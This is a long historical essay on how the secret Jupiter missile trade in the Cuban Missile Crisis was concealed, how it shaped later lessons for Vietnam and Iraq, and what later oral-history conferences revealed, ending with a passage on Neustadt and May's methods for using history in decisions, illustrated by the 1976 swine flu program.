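McGeorge Bundy later insisted that the American promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey had been a private assurance and not a bargain. The distinction is thin, because each side had to do something in return for what it got. The Americans would withdraw their missiles only after the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, and the assurance would lapse if Moscow ever mentioned it.

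### Who knew

In his memoir, excerpted by the National Security Archive, Bundy names the nine people who decided on the message in the Oval Office. They were the Kennedy brothers, Bundy, Rusk, McNamara, Ball, the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, the deputy defense secretary Roswell Gilpatric, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. They agreed to tell nobody else.

In *What Did LBJ Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis?*, published by History News Network, the journalist and historian Max Holland counts four regular ExComm members whom the president left out. General Maxwell Taylor and Douglas Dillon had argued hard against a trade. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wanted the Jupiters removed, but he was a Republican. The fourth was Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who on October 27 had called the Jupiters "not worth a damn" and minutes later compared trading them to appeasement.

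Holland concludes from Johnson's secret recordings that Johnson never learned of the missile trade, even as president. The recordings contain only a few references to the crisis, so this is partly an argument from silence, but other evidence supports it. A writer for the Washington Monthly asked Sorensen for a list of the people who knew, and Johnson was not on it. McNamara, the only other person on the list who was still alive, said he had not told Johnson.

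### How the Kennedys made the cover story

Within hours of Khrushchev's announcement on October 28, Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents and misled them. He told Truman that the United States had rejected the Soviet demand that it remove its missiles from Turkey, and that the Soviets had then gone back to their earlier proposal. Eisenhower, who had dealt with Khrushchev as president, asked whether the Soviets had attached any other conditions. Kennedy said no, apart from the promise not to invade Cuba.

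In December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account of the crisis by Charles Bartlett, a close friend of the president, and Stewart Alsop. It opened with a remark by Rusk: "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." Rusk was supposedly describing Soviet ships that stopped just short of the American blockade on October 24. In *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Michael Dobbs (2008) found from American and Soviet records that this encounter never took place. Khrushchev had turned the ships carrying missiles around more than a day earlier, and they were over 500 miles from the American warships.

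The article also quoted an unnamed official who said that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich" because he was willing to trade American bases for Soviet ones. Stevenson had told the president on October 17 that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. Three days later, according to *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022), Stevenson suggested offering to give up the American naval base at Guantánamo, with talks on the missiles in Turkey and Italy to follow. The article was broadly right about Stevenson, but it misled readers by implying that Kennedy had refused any such trade. As Dobbs points out, the main difference was that Stevenson would have offered the trade at the start, while Kennedy kept it for the last moment.

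Accounts differ on how responsible Kennedy was for the attack. The historian Gregg Herken, drawing on Alsop's letters and interviews with Alsop's family, writes that Kennedy penciled the Munich line into a draft himself. Alsop said that he had returned the marked page to the president and that it no longer existed. Bartlett remembered only that he had shown Kennedy the passage and that Kennedy had asked whether he was going to use it. Even in Bartlett's milder version, Kennedy knew about the passage and let it stand, then wrote to Stevenson that he had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis. Kennedy had faced the same comparison himself on October 19, when General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, likened the blockade to Munich.

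Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* came out in 1969, a year after his assassination. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that Kennedy drafted it to help his presidential campaign and that Sorensen edited it heavily. In January 1989, at a Moscow conference of veterans of the crisis, Dobrynin complained that the book did not show that the Turkish missiles had been part of the settlement. Sorensen then admitted that he had taken this out, although Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" about it.

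The edited book still shows Robert Kennedy telling Dobrynin that there can be no deal under pressure, but that the missiles will be gone soon after the crisis. A year later, Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official who had worked on both crises, called this a significant concession in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970). The secret was therefore close to complete only from 1962 to 1969, a period that includes the whole American escalation in Vietnam.

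### What the tapes corrected

*Thirteen Days* also credited Robert Kennedy with the idea of accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second, which supposedly ended the crisis. Admirers called this the "Trollope ploy," after a scene by Anthony Trollope in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. Sheldon Stern, the Kennedy Library's historian for more than twenty years, listened to the secret White House recordings and argues in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe* that the ploy did not happen.

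On the tapes for October 27, the president kept returning to the Turkish missiles while his advisers tried to steer him away from them. He said that to any rational person Khrushchev's offer "will look like a very fair trade," and that they could not ignore it because Khrushchev had made it in public. Bundy warned that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance thought a trade would do serious harm. Robert Kennedy feared that even considering it would spoil the chance of a deal on Khrushchev's first offer. The president replied that they might have to fly 500 bombing sorties and perhaps invade Cuba "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey." He agreed to try a letter based on the first offer, but predicted that Khrushchev would raise Turkey again.

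As a fallback for Kennedy, Rusk also arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to be ready to pass a plan to the secretary-general, who would then publicly propose that both sides remove their missiles. Kennedy could have accepted this as a neutral suggestion. He never had to decide whether to use the plan, so it shows that he was preparing for a public trade but not that he would certainly have made one. It became known only because Rusk disclosed it some twenty-five years later.

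Stern may go slightly too far in calling the ploy a myth. Kennedy's letter did take up the first offer, as his brother had urged, and the tapes leave out most of the brothers' private conversations. But the tapes clearly show that the president was more willing to make concessions than almost anyone advising him, and this was the point that mattered most for later policy.

The correction spread slowly. When Stern explained it to a television crew for fifteen minutes, the program used about five seconds and cut to Martin Sheen, who had played Kennedy, praising the ploy. Decades after the disclosures, Stern still found the old stories in a major biography of Johnson, as he described in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*.

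### How the secret changed the evidence

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that pressure alone can make a nuclear power retreat and that it takes both pressure and a concession. If pressure alone is enough, assume the chance of a Soviet withdrawal is 0.8 whether or not Kennedy makes a concession. If a concession is also needed, assume the chance is 0.8 with one and 0.1 without one.

A person who believes that Kennedy conceded nothing should then raise the probability that pressure alone is enough from 50 percent to

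0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89 percent.

A person who knows about the trade should stay at 50 percent, because the withdrawal was equally likely on either view. Hiding the trade made the withdrawal look like strong evidence for firmness.

Even so, the public facts did not support the lesson that firmness wins without concessions. The American promise not to invade Cuba was public, and Khrushchev said at the time that his purpose was to protect Cuba. Americans who thought he had received nothing treated this promise as worthless, probably because few of them believed their government had been planning an invasion.

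### Graduated pressure in Vietnam

In the spring of 1963, Bundy told the Harvard Club of Boston that the crisis had "extraordinary pedagogical importance," according to Commentary. Two years later, he and McNamara advised Johnson to bomb North Vietnam in gradually increasing steps.

The best evidence that anyone modeled this policy on Cuba comes from *Interview III* with Cyrus Vance (1970), who was deputy defense secretary when the policy was adopted. He said that he and his colleagues had watched gradual force produce "a very successful result" in the missile crisis and had expected "rational people on the other side" to respond to the same treatment in Vietnam by seeking a political settlement. Vance had been secretary of the Army in 1962 and was not in the Oval Office when the president decided on the trade. He was explaining his own mistake, so he probably did not bring up Cuba to make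 himself look good.

But he was speaking five years after the decision, without documents, and he warned the interviewer that his memory might be faulty. In the same answer, he also attributed gradualism to civilian officials' fear that too much force would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war. Khong traces that fear to Korea.

The journalist Henry Brandon wrote in 1969 that the approach to North Vietnam was "born of the Cuban missile crisis." Ellsberg saw little resemblance and doubted the connection until he read *Thirteen Days* and found the evidence "powerfully suggestive." In the book, McNamara favors a blockade because it is a limited pressure that the United States can increase as circumstances require. In late 1964 John McNaughton, McNamara's aide, described one option for Vietnam in much the same way, as a "crescendo" of military moves that Washington could speed up, slow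 down or stop. Both times, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed limited measures and wanted an immediate heavy attack.

Ellsberg also suggests that officials may have learned a less obvious lesson, that limited measures could work even when advisers said they would not. In 1962 the chiefs and Dean Acheson had said that a blockade would not work, and years later Acheson still called its success a "hundred-to-one shot." When the chiefs made a similar argument about Vietnam, and intelligence analysts doubted that limited bombing would move Hanoi, McNamara and Bundy could remember that such warnings had been wrong before.

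All this makes it likely that the missile crisis had some influence on Vietnam policy, but it doesn't show that the secrecy was to blame. McNamara and Bundy were in the Oval Office on October 27 and knew that Kennedy had given up the Jupiters, yet they still recommended graduated pressure on North Vietnam. They may have thought the concession too small to matter, or described the crisis as a triumph of controlled force for so long that they came to believe it. The former defense secretary Clark Clifford wrote that their success against Moscow made them feel that no country as small as North Vietnam could stand up to American power. They could have become overconfident in this way even though they knew about the trade.

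Graduated pressure was also older than the missile crisis. Ellsberg traces it to 1961, when Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, another Kennedy adviser, proposed it as a possible policy toward North Vietnam. By late 1964 it had purposes unrelated to coercing an opponent as Kennedy had coerced Khrushchev. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, another volume of the Defense Department's secret history, lists raising morale in Saigon as one of the policy's main objectives.

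The comparison between Vietnam and Cuba was poor even apart from the Jupiter trade. Ellsberg points out that the missiles in Cuba were few and visible, that Khrushchev could order them home, and that American aircraft could attack them directly if he did not. Khrushchev could also give them up without endangering his government. North Vietnam's leaders were being asked to abandon a war for the future of their country, and bombing the North would not remove their forces from the South. Congress and the allies had also strongly backed Kennedy over Cuba, which made his threats believable. Vance could have noticed all these differences in 1965. He said that American officials had not understood the North Vietnamese or what would motivate them.

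Ball, who also knew about the trade, used the crisis to argue for restraint. Writing about mining Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, he asked in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* whether the Soviet Union could submit to a blockade a second time. He thought it might retaliate elsewhere, perhaps in Berlin. In his view, Khrushchev's retreat in 1962 made it harder to count on another.

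Others cited the crisis mainly to win arguments. In televised hearings, Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, presented it as an example of successful moderation that Johnson ought to follow. In a recording published by History in Pieces, Johnson complains to Bundy, correctly, that Fulbright had favored bombing Cuba at the time. Neither man's view of Vietnam seems to have depended on what happened in 1962.

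### Iraq in 2002

On October 7, 2002, President George W. Bush argued for confronting Iraq in a speech in Cincinnati. He said the United States could not wait for proof that might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud," and he quoted Kennedy's televised address on Cuba. Kennedy had said that a country could be in the greatest danger before anyone fired a nuclear weapon.

Several of Kennedy's advisers, who were about to meet in Havana for the fortieth anniversary of the crisis, objected at once. Sorensen, who had written the line, said that Kennedy had specifically ruled out a preemptive strike (Kornbluh 2012, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*). McNamara called Kennedy's policy "the reverse of preemption."

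Dobbs argues that the planners of the Iraq war believed the story of the eyeball-to-eyeball confrontation and concluded that a president's will could overcome any obstacle. He offers little evidence of this beyond Bush's speech, and he says himself that Bush was using history to prepare the public for war. No private note or memorandum comparable to Vance's interview connects the decision to Cuba. Secrecy can't explain the speech either, because Sorensen had made his admission thirteen years earlier. The line Bush quoted was genuine, but he left out Kennedy's choice of a blockade over an air strike, which had been public since October 1962.

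### Did the trade change Khrushchev's mind?

The old lesson would be partly right if Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he heard about the promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kornbluh writes that by October 27 Khrushchev had already told his colleagues he wanted a politically acceptable way to dismantle the missile sites. Fursenko and Naftali conclude that Khrushchev argued for retreat at the leadership's meeting on October 28 before Dobrynin's report arrived. In his memoirs, Khrushchev called the promise "symbolic" because the Jupiters were obsolete.

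However, Khrushchev immediately asked for written confirmation of the trade, which suggests he saw some value in it. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein emphasize the tone of Robert Kennedy's message as well as the offer. Kennedy told Dobrynin that if the United States bombed the missile sites, the Soviet Union would undoubtedly strike back in Europe and millions would die. Someone relying only on threats would not say this, because it suggests he is afraid to carry them out. They think Robert Kennedy was asking for help in avoiding a war, and that this made it easier for Khrushchev to withdraw.

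Most likely, fear of war and the American promise not to invade Cuba had brought Khrushchev to the point of retreat, and the offer to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey made the retreat quicker and easier to defend to his colleagues. If so, pressure mattered more than writers who stress the trade sometimes allow. But Kennedy did not know what Khrushchev was about to decide. Later presidents drew their lesson from how Kennedy had behaved, and the cover story gave a false account of that. He had made a concession he expected to need, and had begun preparing a public version of the trade in case the private offer failed.

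### Would the truth have changed policy?

Barton Bernstein (2012), in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, asks whether Johnson would have held so firmly to a tough policy in Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy's greatest success involved a concession. Johnson felt a strong rivalry with Kennedy. The *Washington Monthly* writer suggests that Johnson, who called the Jupiters worthless in 1962, may have decided he had been too soft then.

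Holland, who has looked at Johnson's side of this more closely than anyone, doubts that any discovery about Cuba would have changed Johnson's course in February 1965. Johnson believed then that the communist powers were testing him, and he remembered what happened to presidents who "lost" a country. Holland thinks the truth might have made Johnson readier to look for a face-saving settlement by early 1966, when force was plainly not working. But he admits that it might have made no difference, since the public would still have believed the myth and judged Johnson by it.

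Kennedy could have told Johnson the truth about the trade in private with little risk, or one of the men who knew could have done so after November 1963. Announcing the trade in October 1962 would have been riskier, because Kennedy feared that it would split NATO, and congressional elections were nine days away when Khrushchev accepted. If Kennedy could not have kept the trade secret, he might have hesitated longer over it while the military pressed for an attack. In 1982 six ExComm veterans wrote in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that friends cannot "be led by silence," but the administration had dealt with Turkey by staying silent.

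Knowing about the trade would have given Johnson a precedent for compromise, but Kennedy's concession had been easier to make. Kennedy had wanted the Jupiters out of Turkey for some time and thought they had no military value. North Vietnam was demanding control of the South, and Johnson had no comparable concession that he was already willing to make.

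## What changed when veterans of the Cuban crisis compared memories?

Between 1987 and 2002, veterans of the Cuban Missile Crisis held six meetings at which they compared their memories with one another's and with their own governments' papers. One was the Moscow conference where Sorensen admitted cutting the Jupiter trade from *Thirteen Days*. The psychologist James Blight organized the meetings with janet Lang, an epidemiologist, and the political scientist David Welch joined their work early on.

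According to UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War*, Blight began studying security in the early 1980s because he feared that President Reagan might start a nuclear war. He chose the missile crisis although most historians thought there was nothing new to learn about it. In 1986 the scholar Eliot Cohen published an article called "Why We Should Stop Studying the Cuban Missile Crisis."

### How the method works

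Blight and his colleagues called their method critical oral history. They bring together decision-makers from each side of a crisis and scholars who have studied it, and give them documents, many newly declassified. Nobody reads a prepared paper, and the discussion lasts several days, including over meals and drinks. The organizers also compile an annotated chronology of the crisis. Gould (2003) reports in *Living in the Question?* that Blight considered this chronology "absolutely essential."

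A document can show that a participant has a date wrong, and a former opponent can object to a flattering story. Memory can also fill gaps in the written record. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the tapes of their meetings destroyed, and only 31 pages of notes survive from the period of the crisis.

Thomas Blanton directs the National Security Archive, which supplied many of the documents. His fiftieth-anniversary essay for the Cold War International History Project gives an example of what memory can add. Sorensen recalled someone asking Dean Acheson how the Soviets would respond to an air strike on Cuba. Acheson expected them to destroy the American missiles in Turkey, which would oblige the United States to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen then, Acheson said he hoped that cooler heads would prevail. The documents do not record this exchange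 word for word, so it rests on the word of Sorensen, who had no reason to present Acheson favorably. Gould quotes the organizers' admission that faulty memories had several times sent scholars on "wild goose chases."

### From Hawk's Cay to Havana

| Meeting | Who took part | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's Cay, Florida, March 1987 | Americans | Rusk's fallback plan for a public missile trade |
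| Cambridge, Massachusetts, October 1987 | Americans and Soviets | Soviet views of Khrushchev's motives |
| Moscow, January 1989 | Americans, Soviets and Cubans | The Jupiter trade and the American covert campaign against Cuba |
| Antigua, January 1991 | Americans, Soviets and Cubans | How Castro came to urge a nuclear strike |
| Havana, January 1992 | The same three sides, with Castro | Tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba |
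| Havana, October 2002 | The same three sides, with Castro and naval veterans | The near use of a nuclear torpedo |

At Hawk's Cay, Kennedy's advisers discovered that some of them had been much more frightened than others in 1962. They still disagreed about what the government should have done, according to a bibliography from the publisher Macmillan. If the least frightened were also the keenest on an air strike, that would fit Cohen's theory that leaders learn caution from fear. But they may have been less frightened because they already trusted in force.

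Each meeting tended to produce documents for the next. Shortly before the 1992 conference, the American government released the letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev, after a lawsuit by the National Security Archive. Castro was scheduled to attend only the opening and closing discussions. He stayed up all night reading the letters, in which the other two leaders had bargained over his country without him, and then attended all four days. The Archive's staff gave him more than 10,000 pages of American documents, and he began to bring out Cuban ones.

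### The campaign against Cuba

After the Bay of Pigs landing failed in 1961, the Kennedy administration began Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign to bring down Castro. The first secret files on it came out just before the Moscow conference. One paper from July 1962, on the letterhead of McNamara's office, included the option to "use a provocation and overthrow the Castro-Communist regime by U.S. military force." Morgan adds that American forces held an exercise in the Caribbean that year to remove an imaginary dictator named Ortsac, which is Castro spelled backward.

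McNamara told the Moscow conference that if he had been a Cuban leader, "I think I might have expected a U.S. invasion." He still denied that the United States had planned one. These statements could both be true, since listing invasion as an option did not mean choosing it. But Cuban leaders could not know what Kennedy would choose, and what they could see looked like preparation for an attack. Kennedy's pledge not to invade, which many Americans had dismissed as an empty concession, therefore had some value for Khrushchev.

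The files are less helpful on why Khrushchev sent the missiles. Blanton thinks they support the Soviet claim that the main aim was to defend Cuba. Morgan objects that Khrushchev could have announced a defense pact and sent troops and conventional weapons, or even short-range nuclear ones. Any of these might have deterred an invasion without threatening American cities, whereas secretly sending long-range missiles made an attack more likely. That is a good argument against the choice, but Khrushchev may still have mainly wanted to protect Cuba and misjudged how to do it.

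### The Cuban side of the crisis

In November 1990 Castro published the letter that had alarmed Khrushchev in 1962. At Antigua two months later, the head of the Soviet foreign ministry's archives read out a cable from Aleksandr Alekseev, the ambassador who had helped Castro draft the letter during the night of October 26. Alekseev had asked Castro whether he meant that the Soviet Union should strike first. Castro said that he did not want to put it so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, "we should wipe them off the face of the earth." He saw only a five percent chance that they would not attack.

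Blight and Lang (2018) argue that Castro was rational, given his belief that Cuba was doomed. Jorge Risquet, a senior Cuban official, told the Antigua meeting that Havana had no idea Kennedy and Khrushchev were close to a settlement. An American attack was also possible, since Kennedy had told his commanders to be ready by October 29 or 30. This explains Castro's belief fairly well but does less to justify his advice, because destroying the United States would not have saved a single Cuban. Blight and Lang answer that Cubans who expected to die anyway wanted their deaths to mean something.

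The political scientists Mark Laffey and Jutta Weldes have criticized the project for leaving Cuba out at first, and they are right about the early meetings. No Cubans attended the first two, and those who went to Moscow were invited by the Soviets, which surprised the Americans. As late as 1990, Sorensen told Blight and Lang that the Cubans had been "bit players." *Thirteen Days* also neglects Cuba. Its last chapter urges leaders to put themselves in the other country's shoes but mentions Cuba only in the name of the crisis.

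Leaving Cuba out distorted both the story of the crisis and the lesson drawn from it. Accounts limited to Washington and Moscow described two leaders who were both looking for a way out, but Castro did not expect there to be one.

### Ninety-eight tactical warheads

At the 1992 conference, General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the Soviet deployment, mentioned almost in passing that the forces in Cuba had included short-range tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invading force. McNamara pulled at his headphones and shouted that something was wrong with the translation.

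American planners in 1962 assumed that warheads for the long-range missiles were in Cuba but discounted smaller ones. On October 26 John McCone, the CIA director, showed Kennedy a photograph of a launcher and told him it could fire nuclear rockets at troops, but nobody pursued the point. Some scholars did not believe Gribkov, but later documents showed that there were even more of these weapons than he had said. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for light aircraft.

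The Soviet tactical nuclear weapons stayed in Cuba until December 1, more than a month after the crisis had supposedly ended. Moscow first intended to leave them there and train Cubans to use them. Then Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons. Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to calm Castro, decided that he was too unpredictable an ally. Mikoyan told him that an unpublished Soviet law forbade transferring the weapons, although no such law existed.

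Blight and Lang write that technicians in Cuba made 162 warheads ready to fire, but according to the Archive's figures, only 134 were on the island. The total of 162 includes 24 warheads that never left their ship and four on submarines.

It is harder to establish who could have ordered the use of the tactical weapons. Gribkov said that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had permission to use them if the Americans landed. A draft order of September 8 would have allowed this if Pliyev could not reach Moscow. The defense minister never signed it, but Gribkov and other veterans said he had given the same instruction orally. On October 27 Moscow categorically forbade any use without its orders. The Archive's editors reason that Moscow would hardly have been so worried unless commanders thought they had permission. They conclude that Soviet forces would almost certainly have used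 the weapons against a landing.

The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok disagree. They worked partly from military files that Russia declassified in May 2022, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*. In a passage from their article quoted in Haas's *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), they write that Soviet troops had no delegated authority to launch missiles at the United States, and they doubt that the troops had authority to use the shorter-range weapons. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Radchenko suggests a simpler reason for Moscow's repeated bans: the Soviet military had never done anything like this and had no set procedures.

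The written evidence favors Radchenko and Zubok. An unsigned order is at least as strong a sign that permission was withheld as that it was given. But troops could still have used the weapons without permission. Morgan notes that the cruise missile warheads had no security devices, so a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched one. On October 27 officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's orders, and none of them was punished.

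Suppose there was a one in five chance that Kennedy would have invaded. If Soviet forces were 90 percent likely to use a nuclear weapon against the landing, the overall risk of nuclear use was 18 percent. If the later research lowers that likelihood to 30 percent, the overall risk falls to 6 percent, which is a large correction but still a terrible risk.

### The submarine B-59

The surprise at the 2002 Havana conference was that four Soviet submarines near Cuba had each carried one nuclear torpedo. The crews of the American ships hunting them had not known this, and they dropped small practice charges to signal the submarines to surface. John Peterson, a retired captain who had served on one of the destroyers, explained that frustrated sailors had packed the charges in toilet paper tubes so that they would sink farther before going off. Vadim Orlov, who had been aboard the submarine B-59,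 said the effect was like being inside an oil drum while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. Together, the two accounts explained how a signal the Americans thought harmless could feel like an attack to the men in the submarine.

Orlov's fuller story appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In it, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouts, "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then controls his anger, consults two other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, and surfaces the submarine. Orlov's account does not include the vote described in a more dramatic version from Arms Control Wonk (2010), in which three officers vote on whether to fire and only Arkhipov votes against it.

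Arkhipov described the events differently in a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive later published. In his account, B-59 had to surface because its batteries were exhausted, and Savitsky was blinded and shocked by what he met there. Morgan also places the danger on the surface, amid searchlights and warning shots from an aircraft. He writes that Savitsky began to go below to launch the torpedo, but a man carrying signaling equipment briefly blocked the ladder, which gave Arkhipov time to persuade Savitsky that this was not an attack.

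Arkhipov had died by 2002, so he and Orlov could not compare their memories in person. He was not a neutral witness either. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), he calls an earlier newspaper story about the submarines "vile," and he may have played down the danger to protect the navy's reputation. Radchenko calls the oral histories contradictory and cites another historian's judgment that the chance of a nuclear war starting this way was "exceedingly small." The evidence supports the claim that an exhausted captain with a nuclear torpedo thought he was under attack, but it does not show that he was one vote away from firing.

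### McNamara's road to luck

In 1965 McNamara still trusted controlled pressure enough to recommend it against North Vietnam. The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* recounts that by the early 1980s he and Bundy, alarmed by Reagan, were telling the public that American nuclear superiority had not resolved the missile crisis. When Blight met him a few years later, McNamara rejected the idea of managing crises and wanted to prevent them and eliminate nuclear weapons. After the 1989 conference he came to think that empathy with the enemy was the most important means of preventing nuclear war. He said "We're damned lucky to be here" in 1992, after Gribkov's disclosure.

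So McNamara already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons when he learned about the tactical warheads and the submarine. Those discoveries can only have made him surer, and they were very welcome to someone already campaigning for abolition. His concession in Moscow is better evidence that he changed his mind, because it put part of the blame for the crisis on the administration he had served.

Luck only partly explains why the crisis ended peacefully. Blanton describes notes from the Soviet leadership's meetings that show Khrushchev pulling back almost as soon as Kennedy announced the blockade. Khrushchev told his commanders not to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. Both leaders' restraint made a settlement possible, and luck kept an officer in Cuba or on a submarine from wrecking it. Despite their doubts about delegated authority, Radchenko and Zubok also say in *Blundering on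 the brink* that peace often depends on "pure chance."

People who agree about the role of luck in the crisis can still disagree about what to do. Blight and Lang conclude that governments must abolish nuclear weapons. Radchenko thinks the Moscow–Washington hotline, missiles that can survive an attack, and tighter control over launches have probably made the world less dangerous than it was in 1962. A close call shows that the old arrangements were unsafe, but not whether to repair them or get rid of the weapons.

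### Hindsight, reputation and a host in power

People who know how something turned out tend to think they saw it coming. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated this hindsight bias using President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. They asked students before the visits how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

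The missile crisis ended peacefully, so hindsight bias should make veterans think that peace had always been likely. McNamara instead came to think it had been less likely than he had believed, so the bias is a poor explanation for his main conclusion. It is a bigger problem for memories of fear, because someone who has just heard about 98 unsuspected warheads may recall being more frightened in 1962 than he was. Blight most wanted to recover what the decision-makers had felt, which is the hardest thing to check against documents. The White House tapes help with Kennedy's advisers, but no such recordings exist from the submarines or Castro's bunker.

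Concern for reputation affected what all three sides said. Kennedy's advisers wanted to protect his good name, and Soviet veterans preferred to say they had come to defend a small ally. These motives often conflicted, which was the great advantage of comparing accounts. Dobrynin, for example, gained from exposing what Sorensen had hidden.

This check was much weaker for Cuba. Castro still ruled the country, decided which of its papers to release, and closely supervised the introduction to his published letters. He told the 1992 conference that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing, and no Cuban in the room was likely to contradict him. However, he did publish his letter to Khrushchev, even though it made him look reckless to most of the world.

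Castro was the only one of the three leaders who could still have used what the meetings uncovered. Kennedy and Khrushchev were long dead. McNamara, who had left the Pentagon in 1968, was 75 when he heard about the tactical weapons. At the 2002 conference, a scholar told Castro that a peace message he had received through Brazil in October 1962 had come from Washington, with Kennedy's approval. Castro said he would have scoffed at it anyway.

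Later leaders could learn from the crisis only through retellings or their own memories of it from when they were young. Radchenko thinks the crisis helps explain why President Biden, who was 19 that October, was so cautious with Russia over Ukraine. Biden's age fits Mannheim's theory, but a president who had never heard of B-59 would also have had good reason to avoid war with a nuclear power. Radchenko considers it useful to remember how close the crisis came to war, as long as the memory does not "paralyse will." He also concludes that Kennedy's firmness helped make Khrushchev more careful afterward, a lesson McNamara seldom stressed.

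## Can leaders be taught to use history better?

McNamara did most of his rethinking of the missile crisis after he left office. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wanted officials to question their use of the past before they made a decision. Neustadt was a political scientist who had advised Kennedy, and May was a historian who had found that policymakers usually seize on the first analogy they think of. The two taught a course at Harvard for legislators, ambassadors and military officers on using history better, and in 1986 they published its methods in *Thinking in Time*.

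### The methods

The book contains nearly a dozen methods, by the count of Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*. The main ones make up a procedure:

1. List what is known about the present situation, what is unclear, and what people are only presuming.
2. For every analogy that anyone raises, list its likenesses to the present and its differences from it.
3. Find out how the problem arose, by drawing a timeline back to its beginning and asking who did what, when, where and why.
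4. Ask what new fact would change a presumption.
5. Place the people and organizations involved in their own histories, noting the events that probably shaped their outlook.

The first step is meant to stop officials from discussing what to do before they agree on what is wrong. In the second, May wanted officials to list at least three similarities and three differences before moving on. A 1986 review of the book in The New York Review of Books uses Truman's war in Korea to show why. Truman reasoned from the 1930s, when the League of Nations had failed to turn back aggressors. That comparison supported driving the North Koreans out of the South, but not conquering the North, which was far more than anyone thought the League should have done. Such a list might have shown Truman that he had gone beyond his own analogy.

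Neustadt and May summed up the third step as a rule to ask "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?" They called the fourth step Alexander's question, after a doctor who raised it at a 1976 meeting about swine flu.

### How 1918 took over the swine flu decision

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu, a type of virus that scientists blamed for the pandemic of 1918. By the estimates of the time, that pandemic had killed 20 million people, 500,000 of them Americans.

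Joseph Califano, the next secretary of health, later asked Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to study the government's response. *The Swine Flu Affair* describes how the perceived danger grew as word of it moved up through the government. When the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on March 10, most had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody mentioned a number, and few expected a severe disease. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum in which he called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and gave the American death toll of 1918. On March 15 a staff meeting at the health department turned into an exchange of stories about 1918. The secretary, David Mathews, then wrote to the budget director, "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976." He seems to have got this figure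 by doubling the 1918 toll because the population had doubled.

Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard terrible stories about the 1918 flu pandemic from his father, a doctor. Mathews gave President Gerald Ford a new history of the pandemic. On March 24 Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States."

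Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar, who ran the program, remembered this differently. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), they write that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up with the White House. But Sencer mentioned 1918 in the second numbered fact of the memorandum, which counts against their account.

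Officials also had reasons to act that did not depend on 1918. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the risk had seemed too small to spend money on. One participant in the White House discussions expected Sencer's memorandum to leak if Ford rejected it, and called it "a gun to our head." Any deadly disease might have produced this fear of blame, but officials based the scale of the disaster they imagined on their memory of 1918.

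### Filling in the lists

Officials could have written the first list on March 10, using only what they had at the time:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen recruits had fallen ill, one had died, and perhaps 500 had caught the virus | Whether the virus would spread again | A new type of flu virus always brings a pandemic |
| It had passed from person to person | How severe the disease would be | An outbreak would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate |
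| Weeks of searching had found no such spread outside the camp | Why another flu virus had become dominant at Fort Dix | The vaccine was safe and would work in children |
| People under 50 had no antibodies to it | How many people would come for shots | Manufacturers could get insurance |
| Manufacturers had to order eggs soon to make the vaccine in time | How quickly the states could vaccinate | The public would trust a program the president announced |

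For the analogy with 1918, the second list might have looked like this:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| The viruses were related | Related viruses had caused only mild illness in the 1920s |
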